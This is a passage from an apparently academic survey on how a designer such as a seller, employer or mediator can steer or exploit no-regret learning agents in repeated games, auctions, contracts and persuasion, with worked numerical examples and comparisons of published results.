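1. Before each round of heads, the learner's two totals are equal. It plays each side with probability 1/2, and the designer earns 0 on average.
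2. After that round the learner's total for heads is ahead, so it leans slightly towards heads. With η = 0.01 the probability is 0.505.
3. The designer now plays tails and earns 0.01 on average. This also makes the totals equal again, and the cycle restarts.

Over T rounds the gain is about ηT/2, or 50 points in 10,000 rounds. In discrete rounds with payoffs between −1 and 1, no designer can beat the continuous-time optimum by more than this. The same method works in other zero-sum games if two of the learner's best responses to a max-min action give different payoffs against one of the pure actions it mixes. The designer splits the max-min action into two actions that average to it, and alternates between them so that the learner's preference keeps flipping.

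In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis showed that large games with random payoffs almost always allow this. But the gain they guarantee is tiny, because it is ηT divided by a multiple of (nm)⁶. For a three-by-three game against Hedge, it is less than ηT/3,000,000. The guarantee shows how the gain grows with η and T, and matching pennies gives a better idea of how large it can be.

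The learner can limit its losses through its step size η. A larger η makes it drop bad actions sooner but overreact more to each move, so passive surplus shrinks like 1/η while active surplus grows like ηT. The two balance when η is of order 1/√T, the usual choice for Hedge, which keeps the total surplus to order √T. Hedge always leaves some probability on bad actions, so a little passive surplus continues to accrue indefinitely. A learner that instead projects its scaled totals onto the set of mixed actions drops inferior actions completely after finitely many rounds, after which no more passive surplus accrues.

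These constructions use mixed moves, but the designer can do without them. In their later paper, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that pure moves retain the passive surplus if the designer plays each action as often as the max-min action requires, rounded to whole numbers. The order doesn't matter, and the designer loses at most one point for each action in the mix. To retain the active surplus, the designer has to keep each action's count within one play of its target throughout the game, because the gain depends on keeping the learner close to indifference in every round.

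## Auctions and contracts with a learning buyer or worker

When the designer is a seller or an employer, both sides' payoffs are sums of money, so it is easy to see who gains and who loses. The method is the same as in the Top and Bottom game. The designer first offers good terms so that the learner's past payoffs favour some action, then worsens the terms and profits until the accumulated payoffs no longer favour that action.

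### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues consider a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. The buyer's value for the item varies randomly each round, and the buyer keeps a separate set of running totals for each possible value. The seller can change what each bid wins and costs but can never charge more than the bid, so a bid of zero is always free.

In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Over 12,000 rounds, its total value to the buyer averages 6,000. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller an average of 3,000 over those rounds, and no other fixed price earns more.

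Suppose the seller instead accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 1 always wins the item, and it costs nothing for the first 6,000 rounds and 1 in every round after that. When the buyer's value is 1, it never loses by bidding 1. When its value is 1/2, it gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 per purchase in the second, so its total gain from bidding 1 reaches zero only at the end. When its value is 1/4, it gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4, so its total reaches zero at round 8,000 and it stops bidding 1 at that value. The seller therefore sells at a price of 1 in every round from 6,001 to 8,000 and in half of the remaining 4,000 rounds, earning 4,000.

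With more options the seller can take almost everything. Suppose every option requires a bid of 1, and each is free for a while before it starts to cost 1. Option 1 is free for the first 600 rounds. Option 2 offers nothing during that time, is free for the next 570 rounds and then costs 1, and later options follow the same pattern on a shrinking scale. Consider a buyer whose value is always 1/2:

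1. By round 600 it has gained 300 from option 1.
2. Option 1 now loses it 1/2 per round, while option 2 would gain it 1/2 per round. The buyer stays with option 1 for another 300 rounds, paying 1 each time, until the two totals meet at 150.
3. It moves to option 2 and gets the item free for 270 rounds. Option 2 then starts to cost 1, option 3 becomes free, and the cycle repeats.

A buyer who values the item at 1/2 pays 1 in about half the rounds, so its average payment is about equal to its value. More generally, a buyer with value v pays in roughly a share v of the rounds, so the same auction works for every distribution of values. Braverman and colleagues' formula implies that 59 such options are enough for the seller to collect at least 90 per cent of the buyer's value in a long enough game.

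| Over 12,000 rounds | Seller | Buyer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price 1/4 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Fixed price 1/2 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Fixed price 1 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Free, then 1 | 4,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 |
| Falling minimum bid | 3,500 | 2,000 | 5,500 |
| Many staggered options | almost 6,000 | almost 0 | almost 6,000 |

The three fixed prices are equally good for the seller but very different for the buyer, so whether the free-then-1 scheme hurts the buyer depends on which one the seller would otherwise have charged.

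With several buyers, the seller has to be more careful about giving the item away, because it can collect the full value only if the item goes to whoever values it most. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless presents an auction that extracts the full value from several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

Braverman and colleagues admit that these auctions look odd, and the auctions work only if the buyer will bid above its value. Overbidding never helps in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, so a sensible buyer leaves those bids out of its learning. Against a mean-based buyer that does this, the seller's best plan is a first-price auction with a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, a bid of 1/2 wins throughout, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 4,000. When the buyer's value is 1,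 it keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because the lower bid starts winning too late for its total payoff to catch up. The seller earns 3,500. For some distributions with values between 1 and H, the best fixed price earns about 1 per round, the falling minimum earns on the order of log log H, and the buyer's full value is on the order of log H. Refusing to overbid can therefore save the buyer a great deal, but it doesn't reduce the seller's revenue to the fixed-price level.

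A buyer can avoid this loss by using a better learning algorithm. In the free-then-1 scheme, the buyer would have kept 500 instead of nothing if, in its value-1/2 rounds, it had copied its behavior from its value-1/4 rounds and stopped buying at round 8,000. Braverman and colleagues have the buyer run a separate no-regret algorithm for each value v and give each algorithm the extra options "bid as I would if my value were v′" for every lower value v′. A buyer with no regret about these options has no reason to pretend its value is lower, which is the condition a truthful auction has to meet. Even a seller that adapts its prices over time then earns at most what the best fixed price would bring, plus an amount per round that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

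### A worker paid a share of output

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to employment. The employer sees whether a project succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. Success is worth 1, and the employer pays the worker a share α of it.

| Effort | Cost to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1/6 | 1/2 |
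| High | 1/2 | 1 |

The worker prefers medium effort to none once their share, α, reaches 1/3, and high effort to medium once it reaches 2/3. If the employer fixes α at either value, they earn 1/3 per round, or 4,000 over 12,000 rounds. No other fixed share earns them more.

Against a mean-based worker, the employer can offer just over 2/3 for 6,000 rounds and then nothing. The middle columns show what each effort level would have earned the worker so far.

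| After round | High | Medium | None | Effort in this phase | Employer earns | Worker earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | High | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 12,000 | −2,000 | 0 | 0 | Medium | 3,000 | −1,000 |

When the pay stops, high effort loses 1/2 per round and medium effort only 1/6, so the worker switches to medium effort. Its total for medium effort takes the remaining 6,000 rounds to fall to zero, and it works unpaid throughout. The employer ends with 5,000, a quarter more than under a fixed contract, and the worker ends with 0.

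Guruganesh and colleagues say that the employer's extra profit here comes at the worker's expense. That is true compared with a fixed share of 2/3, which would have given the worker 2,000 and the pair 6,000 in total. But a fixed share of 1/3 gives the employer the same profit as a share of 2/3 and leaves the worker with nothing. Compared with the 1/3 share, the scheme leaves the worker no worse off and raises the joint total from 4,000 to 5,000.

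For contracts that pay a share of output, the employer's best plan is always to offer one fixed share and then zero. The proof converts any other plan into this form step by step without lowering the employer's profit. Only the average share so far matters to a mean-based worker, so the employer can replace the varying shares in any stretch of constant effort with their average. If the worker is indifferent between two effort levels, a tiny raise makes it choose the higher one, which the employer prefers. Any stretch with a small positive share during the decline can be split into one at the indifference point and one at zero. The first of these belongs with the higher effort level before it, which leaves a single drop. The best plan starts and ends at indifference points, so a computer can find it by trying each pair.

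An employer that can vary pay separately across several outcomes may do better by changing pay gradually than by dropping it to zero all at once. Guruganesh and colleagues found a case with four effort levels in which a more gradual plan earns the employer at least 0.764 per round, while the best plan with a single drop to zero earns at most 0.753.

### When both sides gain

Braverman and colleagues asked whether a buyer could ever benefit from learning in an exploitable way, and Guruganesh and colleagues showed that a worker can. They constructed jobs with n effort levels in which the employer's best dynamic plan multiplies the joint payoff by a factor of order n and the worker's payoff by a factor of order log n. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs.

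A smaller case shows how this happens. Suppose the project succeeds a quarter of the time with no effort, half the time with medium effort at a cost of 0.15, and always with high effort at a cost of 0.55. The worker needs a share of 0.6 to choose medium effort and 0.8 to choose high effort. Either share would leave the employer with 0.2 per round, so the best fixed contract pays the worker nothing, and the employer earns an average of 0.25 per round from projects that succeed without effort. Over 12,000 rounds, the employer gets 3,000 and the worker gets 0.

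If the worker is mean-based, the employer does better by paying a share of 0.8 for 9,000 rounds and then nothing for 3,000. The employer earns 1,800 in the first phase and 1,500 in the second, for a total of 3,300. The worker earns 2,250 and then loses 450, for a total of 1,800. Good pay alone was too expensive for the employer, but it becomes worthwhile when unpaid effort follows. A worker with no swap regret would not supply that effort, so the employer would go back to paying nothing and the worker would miss out on the 1,800.

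### When the employer does not know the end date

As in the Top and Bottom game, the success of these plans depends on when play ends. In the first example, if the job continues past round 12,000 and the employer still pays nothing, the worker stops trying. By round 15,000, a fixed contract would have earned the employer as much. The employer can keep its lead over the fixed contract by returning to a share just over 1/3 at round 12,000. The worker's average share is already 1/3, so it continues making medium effort and the employer stays 1,000 ahead. As total earnings grow, that 1,000 falls from 25 per cent of the fixed contract's earnings at round 12,000 to 12.5 per cent at round 24,000.

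Guruganesh and colleagues proved that no plan, even a randomised one, can keep a given percentage lead over the best fixed contract at every possible end date if the range of dates is wide enough. In this example, their bound rules out a lead of ε once the latest possible end date is more than e^(1/(2ε)) times the earliest, which is about 7 times for a 25 per cent lead and about 150 times for 10 per cent. The proof gives only a sufficient condition, so much narrower ranges may also rule out these leads. If a dynamic plan beats the best fixed contract for a known end date, some lead is possible across any bounded range of dates, but it can be tiny.

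### Persuading a learner

A designer can also steer with information. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. The standard theory assumes that the sender commits to a signalling rule and that the receiver knows both this rule and the probability of each state. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) drops both assumptions. Its receiver learns from experience how to respond to each signal, so a sender that keeps using one rule doesn't need the power to commit to it.

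Suppose 30 per cent of products are good. The receiver gains 1 from buying a good one and loses 1 from buying a bad one, and the sender earns 1 from any sale. The sender's best rule is to recommend every good product and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Half of the recommended products are then good, which is just enough for the receiver to buy, and the sender earns an average of 0.6 per round.

A no-regret receiver may give the sender somewhat less. Lin and Chen proved that the sender's shortfall per round is at most on the order of the square root of the receiver's regret per round, and that no sender can guarantee a smaller order of loss in this example. If the receiver's guarantee allows regret of 0.02 per round, then for any strategy the sender uses, some receiver within that guarantee keeps the sender's payoff at 0.46 or less. This is because a receiver with small average regret δ can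 make a mistake in a fraction √δ of the rounds, where each mistake lowers its own payoff by √δ but can lose the sender a whole sale.

If the receiver has no swap regret for any signal, the sender can exceed the standard value only by an amount proportional to the swap regret per round, even if it knows the state and the receiver's algorithm. The sender can gain more against a mean-based receiver. In one of Lin and Chen's examples, the sender uses signal 1 for state A and signal 2 for state B in the first half of the game, then swaps them. For signal 1 this works like the switch from Top to Bottom, and the receiver settles on an action that gives the sender a payoff of 2. The sender averages almost 1/2 per round, although its standard value is 0. (The paper's payoff table lists one entry as −2, but the calculation uses 0, and the result depends on it being 0.) The receiver ends with about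 0, the same as if it had ignored the signals.

### Learners with private types

In Braverman and colleagues' auction, only the buyer knows its value in each round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) studies the general case, in which the learner's type is drawn each round from a known distribution and only the learner sees it. The designer can still secure the Stackelberg value, computed against a learner that best-responds for every type.

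The designer can earn more than that value even if the learner has no swap regret for each type separately. The regret test for one type pools rounds in which the learner's other types would have acted differently. The types therefore need not all be best-responding to a single commitment in any group of rounds, and the designer can profit from this.

Mansour and colleagues repair the test by swapping complete plans, each of which specifies an action for every type. A rule replaces one plan with another whenever the learner followed the first. If a learner randomises for each type, many different mixtures of plans could have produced the same behaviour, so the definition uses the mixture with the lowest regret. They call this measure polytope swap regret and prove that if its per-round average goes to zero, the designer's long-run average payoff cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. *Strategizing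 against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) uses the same cap to analyse bidding.

This protection takes a lot of computation. The running time of Mansour and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of plans, and a buyer with 10 possible bids has 1,000 plans if there are three possible values and 10 billion if there are ten. Mansour and colleagues also give two faster methods that provide weaker protection.

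Without private types, Mansour and colleagues showed that ordinary swap regret is the right measure of how much a designer can earn beyond the Stackelberg value. If a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which a designer can earn R/2 more than the Stackelberg value in total. In this game, the designer's payoff is half of what the learner would gain from its best swap. A learner that best-responds has nothing to gain from swapping, so the Stackelberg value is at most zero, but the designer can replay the sequence that produced the regret and collect R/2.

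### What decides whether the learner gains

If the leading action changes only a few times, a mean-based learner earns almost exactly what its best single action would have earned over the whole game. Its payoff therefore depends on the average terms the designer attached to each action, and the learner gains from steering if those averages are better for it than the terms of the designer's best fixed offer.

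In both employment examples, the worker's average share determines its payoff. The average was 1/3 in the first job, so the worker did as well as under a fixed share of 1/3 and worse than under 2/3. In the second job, the average was 0.6, compared with a fixed offer of zero. The employer could adjust only one share, and it had to pay for a long period of high effort before it could get unpaid effort.

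The seller with staggered options has more freedom. Each option is free for 5 per cent of the time it is on offer and costs 1 for the rest, so its average price is 0.95. A buyer who values the item at less than 0.95 would lose by taking any single option throughout, but still takes the item in almost every round by moving from one option to the next. The seller can therefore realise the full value of the trade without offering any option at a good average price.

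## Steering when the learner's payoffs or update rule are unknown

A designer that knows the learner's payoffs can secure nearly V against almost any no-regret learner, but may get much less without that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues proved that no designer algorithm can secure V against every no-regret learner, even if the designer knows that the learner's payoff matrix is one of two possibilities.

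### How a learner can hide its payoffs

The proof uses two games that differ only in what the learner earns. The 0.1 in the table stands for any small positive number.

| Designer plays | Learner plays | Designer earns | Learner earns in game 1 | Learner earns in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Left | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top | Right | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | Right | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

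In game 1, the learner always prefers Right, so the designer's best option is to play Bottom, which earns 0.1 per round. In game 2, the learner prefers Left whenever the designer plays Top more than half the time. The designer's best commitment in that game is an even mix of Top and Bottom, which earns 0.5 per round if the learner breaks the tie towards Left.

Now suppose the learner plays Right in every round of both games. The designer observes the same behaviour in both, so its algorithm has to act the same way in both. If the algorithm does well in game 1, it plays Bottom in nearly every round of both games. In game 2 it then earns about 0.1 per round instead of 0.5, a loss of about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. The learner has almost no regret in game 2, because Right is its best response to Bottom.

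A learner that always played Right would not be a no-regret learner, since in game 2 a designer could play Top forever and leave it with nothing. Zhang and colleagues' learner therefore tracks how much the designer has given up by playing Top, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm once the total passes a limit. The limit grows more slowly than T, so the learner's regret per round still vanishes. But it grows faster than the designer's losses in game 1, so the designer's algorithm rarely triggers the switch. A more persistent designer could exceed this limit, but another no-regret learner has a higher limit for that designer.

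In game 2, this deception earns the learner about 1 per round, compared with 0.5 if the designer had known its payoffs, and raises the pair's total from 1 to 1.1. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, showed that for several ways a leader might learn from a follower's responses, the follower can always compute near-optimal false payoffs to act out.

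The theorem is only mildly discouraging, because it relies on a learner built to thwart one particular designer. It gives no reason to think that Hedge or gradient ascent would keep a designer from learning the payoffs in this way. A stronger regret guarantee would not exclude the constructed learner, however. That learner has only two actions, so by Deng and colleagues' result it also has no swap regret. The designer instead needs more information about how the learner updates.

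### What the designer has to find out

The designer doesn't need the learner's whole payoff matrix. It needs to know which of its own mixed actions make each learner action a best response. For a learner action b, these form the region

E_b = {x : xᵀB e_b ≥ xᵀB e_b′ for every b′}

The stag hunt has two such regions, one on each side of the two-thirds mark. Once the designer knows the regions, it can compute the best commitment as it would if it knew the payoffs.

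Different payoff matrices can have the same regions. Multiplying all the learner's payoffs by a positive constant leaves the regions unchanged, and so does adding a bonus that depends only on the designer's action. The designer generally can't distinguish such matrices by observing the learner's play, but it would steer the same way under all of them.

As with known payoffs, the designer plays slightly inside a region, but now it also has to allow for errors in its estimate. It therefore shrinks each estimated region and optimises inside what remains. Suppose every point of the true region is within d₁ of the shrunken one, and the shrunken one is at least d₂ from every other region. If the learner's total regret is at most f, the designer's total shortfall from VT is of order

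f/d₂ + d₁T

When both distances are of order √(f/T), the shortfall is of order √(Tf). If regret is of order √T, the shortfall is of order T^(3/4), the same as when the payoffs are known.

This rate is the best possible for a designer that plays the same mixed action in every round. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the designer earns 0 from Top, 3 from Bottom if the learner plays Left, and 1 from Bottom if the learner plays Right. The learner earns 1 for Top with Left or Bottom with Right. An even mix gives V = 1.5. If the learner's regret can reach 100 points over 10,000 rounds, the designer does best by playing Bottom about 46 per cent of the time. The learner can still keep the designer's total about 2,350 points below the 15,000 it would earn at V per round.

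In the complete method, the designer explores first and then commits. If the share of the T rounds used for exploration goes to zero as T grows, the average loss per round from exploring also goes to zero.

### Two learners whose steps reveal their payoffs

If an ascent learner has only two actions, each of its steps answers a yes-or-no question. The designer plays some mix, waits one round, and checks which action has become more likely. That action is the best response to the mix. (A learner that already puts all its probability on one action may not move at all, which means that action is the best response. Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode misreads one such case, but the repair is easy.)

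A binary search then finds the edge between the two regions. In the stag hunt, the designer hunts stag with probability 1/2, and the learner shifts towards hare. At 3/4 the learner shifts towards stag, at 5/8 towards hare, and at 11/16 towards stag. After seven halvings the designer knows the edge to within 0.008. The whole search, including a test of each pure action, takes 18 rounds.

A designer with m actions can search between each pair of them, m(m − 1)/2 searches in all, and rebuild the boundary from the points it finds. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether anything similar works for learners with three or more actions, because the designer can no longer identify the best response from a step that improves the learner's payoff.

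Their other example allows any number of actions but requires the designer to know more about the update rule. The learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, the gradient rule with noise added to the payoffs. The designer knows the learner's step size and distance measure, so it can work backwards from each step to the payoffs that caused it. For Hedge in the stag hunt with a step size of 0.1, one round in which the designer plays hare multiplies the learner's odds of hare against stag by e^0.2. One round in which it plays stag multiplies the odds of stag against hare by e^0.1. Dividing the exponents by the step size gives the payoff differences, 2 and 1, which are all the designer needs to know about the learner's payoffs.

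When there is noise, the designer repeats each of its pure actions and averages the observations. If each player has three actions and the noise has scale 0.5, about 300 rounds per designer action are enough to estimate the payoff differences to within roughly 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. A learner may add some of the noise deliberately to reveal less about its payoffs, but noise that averages to zero only delays the designer. In a long game, the designer loses on the order of T^(2/3) to exploration, which is less than the T^(3/4) it loses anyway by committing against a learner with regret of order √T.

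Both methods assume that the designer observes the learner's probabilities. A designer that sees only the actions drawn from them would need more rounds.

### Why the learner's memory matters

A designer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs could give up on steering and run a no-swap-regret algorithm itself, which needs only its own payoffs. This is often a poor substitute. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, showed that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret players would gain a fixed amount per round by switching to its Stackelberg commitment. ("Almost every" leaves out special cases such as zero-sum games.)

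There can also be a gap in games with a pure equilibrium. In the game with V = 1.5 above, Bottom always gives the designer a higher payoff than Top, so two no-swap-regret players would settle on Bottom and Right and get 1 each. Steering raises the designer's payoff to 1.5 and cuts the learner's to 0.5. The total stays at 2, so the designer's gain from its knowledge here comes entirely from the learner.

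To find the right commitment, the designer can use older methods that query the learner's responses to various mixed actions. If no region is extremely small, the number of queries Q grows only polynomially with the size of the game. But a learner doesn't answer queries on demand, so the designer has to play each mixed action until the learner's behaviour reflects it. How long that takes depends on how much past play still influences the learner.

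Suppose a learner in the stag hunt best-responds to the designer's average play. To move stag's share of the history from one-third to two-thirds, or back again, the designer needs as many rounds as the game has already lasted. Each move therefore doubles the length of the game, and ten moves multiply it by 1,024. A learner that uses projected gradient ascent responds to a new mix quickly however long the game has lasted, because it has low regret over every stretch of play.

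| What the designer knows about the learner | Rounds needed to find a near-Stackelberg commitment |
|---|---|
| Low regret over every stretch of play | polynomial in Q |
| Low regret over every opening stretch | at most exponential in Q |
| Low regret over the whole game only | impossible in general |

The last two rows nearly contradict each other. They differ because Zhang and colleagues' hiding learner can use up its whole regret allowance at the start, while a learner with low regret over every opening stretch can't. If the designer opens game 2 with a long run of Top, the second kind of learner has to move to Left before the run ends, and this move shows the designer which game it is.

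Brown and colleagues also proved that the exponential number of rounds is sometimes unavoidable. They built games with M designer actions in which the designer has to find the learner's best response to each pure action. The learner also has safety actions, which do reasonably well against a mixture of designer actions and give the designer nothing. A mean-based learner plays a safety action unless one designer action dominates the history. If an action had to make up 90 per cent of the history to dominate it, each further test would make the game ten times longer. Against one mean-based algorithm, the designer therefore needs a number of rounds exponential in M.

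In the same games, the designer can reach V against any no-swap-regret learner in a polynomial number of rounds. While the designer repeats one action, every round in which the learner plays a safety action adds to the learner's swap regret, so the learner has to stop playing safety actions fairly soon. The no-swap-regret guarantee therefore makes V easier to reach, though it also prevents the designer from earning more than V.

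### Settling for a local optimum

Against a mean-based learner, small changes to the average history are much easier to make than large ones. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, therefore have the designer look only for a mixed action x that no small change would improve much. Formally, no x′ within distance δ of x may raise the designer's payoff by more than εδ when the learner best-responds, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

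The designer moves its average play through the regions as follows:

1. It notes the learner's current response b and moves towards the best point for that response, using its current estimate of b's region.
2. If the learner's response changes on the way, the designer has crossed an edge. It backs up, locates the edge and adds it to the estimate.
3. When no worthwhile improvement is left inside the region, it searches for neighbouring regions.
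4. If a neighbour pays more, it steps across and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

The search in step 3 is the difficult part, because a neighbouring region can be so thin that random probing would almost never hit it. Each time the designer finds an edge, it confines the rest of the search to that edge, which removes one dimension and makes thin regions easier to find.

The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of actions but exponential in 1/(εδ). In round t the designer can change its average play by only about 1/t, so an improving step may gain as little as εδ/t. Over N rounds these gains add up to about εδ ln N. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the total gain can't exceed 1, and N can be as large as e^(1/(εδ)), which is e^100 when ε = δ = 0.1. The bound shows how the difficulty grows, but it is too large to use for planning an actual interaction.

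Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that some exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable against fictitious play. In their games, a chain of about 1/ε small regions leads to the only local optimum, and the designer has to go through the regions in order because it can't know in advance where the chain leads. These games need at least 100 learner actions and 100,000 designer actions for ε = 0.1, so smaller games may be easier.

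A local optimum can also be much worse than V. But in security games, where a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker chooses one, any local optimum gives the defender a payoff of V. Security games are therefore the most promising use for the method.

### Using advice about the learner

A designer may have a prediction of the learner's behaviour from an outside model. Handina and colleagues judge such advice by computing the commitment that would be best if the advice were right, then comparing the designer's payoff from that commitment with V. Advice can therefore be quite wrong about the learner's payoffs and still be perfect for the designer's purposes.

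With a good simulator, the designer no longer needs exponentially many rounds, because it can start each query from a short invented history instead of having to outweigh a long real one. If the simulator has low regret over every opening stretch beyond a modest length and its recommended commitment is within δ of V, the designer can get within δ + ε of V in a polynomial number of rounds, even counting its use of the simulator.

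When the quality of the advice isn't guaranteed, the designer would like to follow good advice and fall back on ordinary no-regret learning when the advice is bad. The designer can do this in two-by-two games. Suppose the designer plays its first action with probability p, and the learner earns 8p − 5 from Left and 2p − 1 from Right. The learner prefers Left when p is above 2/3. The designer earns 1 − p if the learner plays Left and −10(1 − p) if it plays Right, so V is 1/3, the designer's payoff at p = 2/3 when the learner plays Left.

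The advice in this example puts the learner's switching point at 0.7, and following it would earn the designer 0.3. The error in the advice loses the designer little, but an error of the same size in the other direction would have left it with about −3.7. The designer can check the advice by playing 0.75 and 0.65. The learner plays Left at 0.75 and Right at 0.65, so the true switching point is between them. This check works on learners that have low regret over every sufficiently long window.

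Handina and colleagues proved that no algorithm can offer this double guarantee in all games and against all no-regret learners. Even when the learner has low regret over every window of φ rounds, confirming a recommended commitment can take on the order of φ × n × m rounds, where n is the number of designer actions and m the number of learner actions. In games where it does, confirming the commitment takes about as much work as finding it without the recommendation. With ten actions each and windows of 100 rounds, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds.

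A weaker guarantee is possible if the designer knows φ and a bound on the learner's regret per window. The designer can try the advice, watch the results and abandon it if necessary. It then does at least as well as in some outcome that two ordinary no-regret learners might have reached, and sometimes strictly better. That outcome may be poor, so this guarantee protects the designer less than a no-regret guarantee would.

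Their experiment models park rangers as the designer and elephant poachers as the learner. When the rangers' algorithm was given the true payoff matrix as advice, it used the matrix and did better. When the matrix was wrong, the algorithm went back to the safer no-regret option. The experiment tested only one matrix of each kind, so it doesn't show how accurate advice has to be before it helps.

### Fitting a model of the learner and planning on it

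In the remaining methods, the designer knows everyone's payoffs but not the update rule, and it steers by adding incentives to the payoffs. It wants to bring a group of learners to a target while spending little on incentives, so V is no longer the benchmark. Even with a good model of the learners, the best plan can be hard to compute, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved for mean-based rules. But a designer that only wants to reach a given target can often do so with a plan that is far from the best.

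*Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learners' mixed actions x change continuously according to an unknown function of x and the current incentives. The designer applies small random incentives for a short time, records how x moves, and fits a polynomial to the data. The fitting method extends *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023), which uses very few observations to identify how players learn but does not try to control them.

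Far too many polynomials would normally fit a handful of data points. Canyakmaz and colleagues rule most of them out by requiring that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and that each learner move in a direction that raises its own payoff. The designer then uses model predictive control. It computes the incentives that the model predicts will bring x closest to the target over the next few steps, with a penalty for incentives that are large or change abruptly. It applies only the first step's incentives, observes the result and plans again.

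In a stag hunt with incentives between 0 and 2, four data points were enough for the designer to bring both learners to stag by about time 8, from starting probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Six were enough to stop the endless cycling in matching pennies. Eleven were enough for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the learners' behaviour is chaotic, so tiny errors grow until a long forecast is useless. Frequent replanning helps because the designer never relies on a long forecast.

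Canyakmaz and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of fitting the model, using the same controller and 100 random starting points. They measured error as the average distance between the learners' final probabilities and the target.

| Fitted model | Stag hunt: error | Stag hunt: cost | Matching pennies: error | Matching pennies: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with the two conditions | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.10 | 226 |
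| Small neural network with penalties | 0.66 | 1,090 | 0.20 | 269 |
| Sparse regression without conditions | 0.78 | 1,270 | 0.28 | 3 billion |

The striking stag hunt result came from a test that suited the method. The simulated learners followed replicator dynamics, a continuous version of Hedge whose formula is a polynomial, so the model could match it almost exactly. In matching pennies, the true rule was not a polynomial, and the advantage over the neural network was much smaller, even though all three methods had 50 data points. The cost of 3 billion presumably came from a model that had failed, since the incentives were between 0 and 1.

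*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the learners' true update rule is on a finite list of candidates. The learners are Markovian, meaning that their next policy depends only on their current policy and the current rewards. Hedge with a fixed step size is Markovian because its current probabilities already summarise the past, but fictitious play is not, because its current action shows only which action has the highest total payoff so far. The designer can practise on simulators of every candidate, but it gets only one run of T steps with the real learners and can't reset them.

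In their stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt and 2 if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer gets 4. Hunting is the better response only if the other player hunts with probability above two-thirds, so learners that start with a lower probability of hunting tend to end up gathering.

Suppose both learners start by hunting with probability one-half and follow Hedge, with a step size of either 0.1 (slow) or 1 (fast), and the designer pays each of them 1 for hunting. Slow learners need ten paid steps to pass two-thirds, and fast learners need two. Always paying for two steps would fail with slow learners, and always paying for ten would waste money on fast ones. The designer can tell which kind it has by observing the first step, after which slow learners hunt with probability 0.51 and fast learners with probability 0.62.

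Huang and colleagues therefore let each payment depend on the whole history. They choose the strategy that maximises

β × (how good the final policy is) − (total payments)

averaged over the candidate rules, where β is the weight on reaching the goal. No other strategy is at least as good on both cost and final outcome for every candidate and better for one. An average could still conceal a failure on one rule, so they add a condition. If some strategy comes within ε/K of the goal for each of the K candidates, a large enough β brings the chosen strategy within ε + ε′ for every candidate.

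The required β is K/ε′ times the designer's maximum total payments. With ten candidates and ε′ = 0.1, the designer has to value one unit of progress towards the goal at 100 times that maximum. The guarantee therefore suits a designer that cares about cost only once it is nearly sure of reaching the target.

When there are only a few candidate update rules, the designer can plan using its current probability for each rule instead of the full history. When there are many, Huang and colleagues split the run in two, and the designer first chooses incentives to identify the rule, then to steer the learner. Canyakmaz and colleagues also explore before they steer, but with random incentives. Their approach can work without a list of candidates, but having a list lets Huang and colleagues' designer choose the incentives that best distinguish the candidates.

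## Steering several learners with payments and advice

Both Canyakmaz and colleagues and Huang and colleagues needed a model of how the learners update before they could choose incentives. A designer that knows everyone's payoffs often doesn't need one. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* that such a designer can move any number of learners to an equilibrium of its choice, assuming only a bound on their regret. The average payment per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

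The designer here, called a mediator, watches n learners play a game with payoffs between 0 and 1 but does not play itself. It picks a target, for now a pure Nash equilibrium. In each round it decides how much to pay each learner for each possible outcome. Payments can't be negative, and the learners count them as part of their payoffs, so the payments also affect regret.

The designer wants both the average amount it actually pays per round and the directness gap to go to zero. The directness gap here adds up the differences between how often each outcome occurs and how often it would occur at the target. The designer pays nothing on a promise if the outcome it depends on never happens, and the method relies heavily on such promises.

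### A small bonus and a large promise

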